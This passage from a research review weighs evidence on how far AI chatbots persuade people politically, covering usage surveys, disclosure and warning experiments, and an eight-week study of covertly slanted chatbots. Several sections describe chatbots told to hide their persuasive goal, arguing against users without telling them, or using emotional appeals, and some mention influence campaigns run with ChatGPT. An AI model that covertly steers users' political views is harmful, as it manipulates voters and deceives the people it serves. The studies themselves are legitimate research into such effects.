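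Tadepalli also points to covert foreign influence campaigns run with ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to find an audience, so they don't show whether their messages would have persuaded one. Like the response rates to campaign texts, they support Simon's point about attention better than Tadepalli's broader claim that the persuasion itself doesn't carry over from experiments to real life.

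### Voters who start the conversation themselves

Some voters now take political questions to chatbots on their own initiative, contrary to the sceptical case's assumption that someone has to seek them out. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people using AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for.

Estimates of how common this is depend on the question asked. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and 13 percent said they used them to get news. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that by mid-October 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, most commonly for purposes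 such as checking facts and candidates' positions. An AP-NORC poll published that month put the share at 21 percent, but its question covered AI in general and included people who only planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

Many people remain wary of using chatbots for politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63 percent were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate.

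Still, 8 percent of adults is nearly five times the 1.7 percent response rate to one campaign's AI texts, and nobody had to pay to recruit them. That removes the expense that made chatbots look so poor in the recalculation above. It also matters less that persuasive effects fade, since a person can ask for advice the night before voting.

These users usually get something quite different from the treatment in the experiments, where researchers told the model to argue for one side. Ordinary chatbots do influence people in other ways. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that they get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. But if they recommend different candidates to different people, much of the effect on the overall result could cancel out. A large net shift would require many chatbots, or one very popular one, to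 favor the same side, whether a developer intended it or nobody had noticed.

Measuring how people would respond to such a slant requires field experiments on everyday use, such as the eight-week one of November 2026, rather than surveys of usage. The possible size of the effect is easier to calculate. If every chatbot consulted by that 8 percent favoured the same candidate and had the 2-point effect from the American experiment, the immediate shift across all adults would be 0.16 percentage points. With the 10-point effect found among opposing voters in Canada and Poland, it would be 0.8 points, enough to change the result of a close election.

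## Tests of the points in dispute

Sceptics blame certain features of the standard design for its large effects. Several recent experiments test this by changing one such feature for randomly chosen participants. Most vary what participants know about the AI, and one replaces the assigned conversation with eight weeks of chatbot use.

### Neutrality and the rating procedure

The original conspiracy study described its AI as neutral, so participants may have trusted it more than they would trust a known advocate. They also rated their theory just after writing out the evidence for it, which could have distorted the first rating. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested both possibilities by changing one feature at a time. Their first study compared eight versions of the procedure among 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

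| Version | Average fall in belief (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| No evidence or reasoning from the AI | 3.8 |
| Advance notice that the AI would try to change participants' minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First rating given before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
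| Participants' own evidence left out of the rated statement | 13.3 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. Unable to use facts, the AI relied instead on analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks.

The second study tested 903 believers with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a control group that chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time even if nothing happens in between, but the control result shows that this explains very little of the 14.6-point drop. A single message tailored to the participant's theory, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

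The similar results in the first study are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from the standard version only if that difference was at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. The 95 percent interval for advance notice ran from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. The researchers calculated a probability of at least 97 percent that advance notice left half or more of the effect in place, so neutrality is very unlikely to be the main cause of the effect, though it could still be a substantial one.

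Neither study could test whether paid participants are unusually persuadable, since everyone came from the same paid panel. Screening reduced 3,988 recruits to 1,290 in the first study and 2,082 to 903 in the second. Much of this was harmless, since the first study excluded 1,828 people because they had not described a conspiracy theory. But the second study also turned away 483 people for using a mobile device, although many people use one to talk to chatbots. Of the participants, 56 percent held a bachelor's degree, compared with 36 percent of American adults aged 25 and over. But they signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so the topic did not attract people who were keen to discuss it.

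### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Disclosure has made a larger difference in political experiments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no notice, a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its goal.

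Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 with the label alone, but only 6.3 when participants had read the instructions. Participants probably learned nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The researchers had chosen 60 issues on which people had proved relatively easy to persuade, so the 12.6-point rise should not be taken as typical of political issues in general.

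A reputation for political bias also makes a chatbot less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale if they saw no warning, and by 0.86 if they were first warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party and that OpenAI's head had political ties to it. The warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). A milder warning, which said that AI systems may be biased but named no side, had no detectable effect.

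Yet Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning can work. Their warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may then present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political attitudes by 48 percent. Adding which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The contrast with DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning suggests that people discount a chatbot more when they suspect a motive than when they are only told it can be wrong.

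These findings conflict less with *Just the Facts* than they seem to. A 28 percent cut in its standard effect would be about 3 points, and a 48 percent cut about 5. With 132 people in the advance-notice group, Costello and colleagues could have missed a reduction of either size. The notices also differed. Conspiracy believers learned that the AI would argue with them, whereas the British participants learned that a campaign had told its chatbot to hide what it was doing, a better reason for suspicion.

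The topic may matter too. Orchinik and Rand studied political issues on which both sides often have reasonable arguments, and they caution that warnings may work differently when an AI is trying to change factual beliefs. If warnings have less effect on factual beliefs, that would help explain the conspiracy result. It can't be the whole explanation, because the partisan warning still reduced persuasion about economic misconceptions, which were largely claims about how the economy works.

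A more general explanation is that people resist more when they have a reason to argue back. Participants who received the strong bias warning wrote and argued more, and those who read the British chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening, with a partner introduced as either a person or an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants argued less and were more persuaded when they were told their partner was an AI, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI.

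Knowing that the partner is an AI may matter less for changing firm beliefs than for changing exercise routines. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which conspiracy believers changed their views about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

An AI does not need to seem neutral to persuade people, but in these political experiments, suspicion reduced the effect by between a quarter and a half. Experiments that conceal the AI's purpose therefore probably overestimate the effect of campaigns that disclose it. Even the British figure of 6.3 points may be too high for such campaigns, because participants had to complete two exchanges before they could move on, whereas outside a study some people would read the notice and leave.

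### Demand effects and AI-written answers

The disclosure experiments also indirectly test for demand effects. If participants were mainly giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, telling them the AI's goal should have made that answer easier to guess and increased apparent persuasion. Instead, persuasion stayed about the same or fell.

This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but a notice about manipulation may create its own demand effect. Participants could infer that the researchers want them to resist, which might account for some of the reduction. None of these experiments included a direct test, which would randomly assign participants to be told either that the researchers expect the AI to succeed or that they expect it to fail.

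Measures other than ratings, such as petition signatures, help to some extent, but they don't always agree with the ratings. When Costello and colleagues instructed an AI to argue for conspiracy theories, it raised participants' belief ratings but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote. Arguing against the theories had a large effect on the posts. Participants may have overstated their new belief on the rating scale, or believed the theory somewhat but not enough to repeat it in public.

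Another worry is that some participants are AI programs, or people who paste in chatbot answers. Researchers now try to screen them out. DiGiuseppe and Robison added an optional coding task that few people would attempt and excluded anyone who finished it in under seven seconds. *Just the Facts* used a language model to check participants' writing for signs of AI authorship. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their contests between AI and human experts.

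These precautions don't measure how many AI-written answers get through. In Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, 13 and 9 percent of recruits failed the attention and bot checks, but those figures don't separate careless people from bots, and they leave out any that passed the checks.

In the second study of *Just the Facts*, the standard conversation and control groups differed by about 13 points. By a rough calculation, AI-written answers could explain the whole difference only if they made up about a quarter of the sample and dropped by 50 points each after the standard conversation, while the real participants' answers did not change at all. That is hard to believe after the screening, but fewer such answers could still inflate the estimate.

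### When the topic has to come up by itself

In all of these tests, researchers still assigned the persuasive conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that feature for some participants. Kalla had earlier helped run the survey experiments in which Chen and colleagues found chatbots more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, so the new study partly tests his own earlier method.

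He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the two effects would be about 1 point and 11 points. Kalla also expresses these effects as changes of 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers.

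Kalla tested both kinds of persuasion in one experiment, which largely rules out recruitment as the cause of the gap. If he had tested only the stealth chatbot, a small effect might have meant that his participants were unusually stubborn or that his questions didn't detect changes of opinion. But people from the same pool did change their minds after the overt conversation, by about as much as in the largest survey results on policy issues. Recruitment could still have inflated both effects, since people willing to use a researcher's chatbot for eight weeks may be more receptive to AI than most.

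The small stealth effect is also imprecisely estimated. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the 95 percent margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for initial attitudes. The true effect could therefore be zero, or as high as about 0.12, which would still be only a third of the estimate for the overt conversation.

The reason stealth persuasion had so little effect is harder to establish because the two treatments differed in more than openness. Kalla's abstract does not report how often the policy came up, how long or forceful the chatbot's arguments were, or when participants answered the final questions.

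How often the topic came up matters most. If participants who raised the policy were moved as much as those who had the overt conversation, the average of 0.034 would imply that the policy came up for only about 9 percent of participants. If it came up for nearly everyone, the hidden arguments must have been weak. In Zaller's terms, the first would be a failure of exposure and the second a failure of acceptance. The difference matters for a chatbot slanted on a subject that people ask about constantly, such as the candidates in the week before an election, because frequent questions could overcome a failure of exposure but not one of acceptance.

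The way people ordinarily use chatbots makes the first explanation plausible. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing accounted for more than three quarters of use. Some requests for information concern politics, but any one economic policy probably comes up rarely, so a stealth persuader that acts only when a particular topic arises may have few opportunities.

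Openness about the chatbot's aim could have affected the result in either direction. The warning experiments suggest that concealing its aim should have helped the stealth chatbot, but it may also have had to argue less directly to keep that aim hidden. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot that hid its intent steered fewer shoppers.

Timing may have favoured the overt conversation, which took place at the end of the eight weeks. The effects of some stealth arguments could have had weeks to fade by then. Earlier studies found that roughly 34 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after about a month. At that rate, the overt effect would fall to between 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations, which is still about four times the stealth estimate, so timing alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

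Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into overtly persuasive conversations. His results support this for a chatbot that can try to persuade users about one economic policy only when it comes up. They provide less evidence about people who go to a chatbot for political advice, since those users bring up the topic themselves.

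### Weeks of use

Longer studies could reveal influence that a ten-minute session misses, for example if people gradually come to rely on a chatbot or trust it more. But most available trials measure something other than political belief.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. At the start, participants reported whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues and in other situations. The main finding is that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

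This is relevant to political influence in one way: people who become more willing to confide in a chatbot may also become more willing to ask it about other things. But a preference for a conversation partner is different from a belief about immigration or taxes, and these chatbots were not designed to promote a political view. Because participants had to use the chatbot every day for a month, the trial is also another form of forced exposure.

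Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The design is closer to ordinary life because it removed a habit that participants already had. About 84 percent of them said that productivity was their most frequent use.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated difference −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference was −0.16 two weeks after they had resumed using AI (p = 0.02). The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

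That last detail suggests a kind of epistemic influence that the persuasion experiments would not detect. If a chatbot replaces conversations with colleagues and friends, it may change which facts and disagreements a person encounters, even if it never argues for anything. The study did not measure this, so it remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by adding questions about political knowledge and opinions to the same design.

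Of these multi-week experiments, only Kalla's combined extended use with an attempt to change political views. Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot had much less effect than one direct argument, so there is no sign of a large cumulative effect. But if the policy came up at most once or twice for most participants, the experiment did not test repeated persuasion and would not show what regular political conversations with the same assistant can do.
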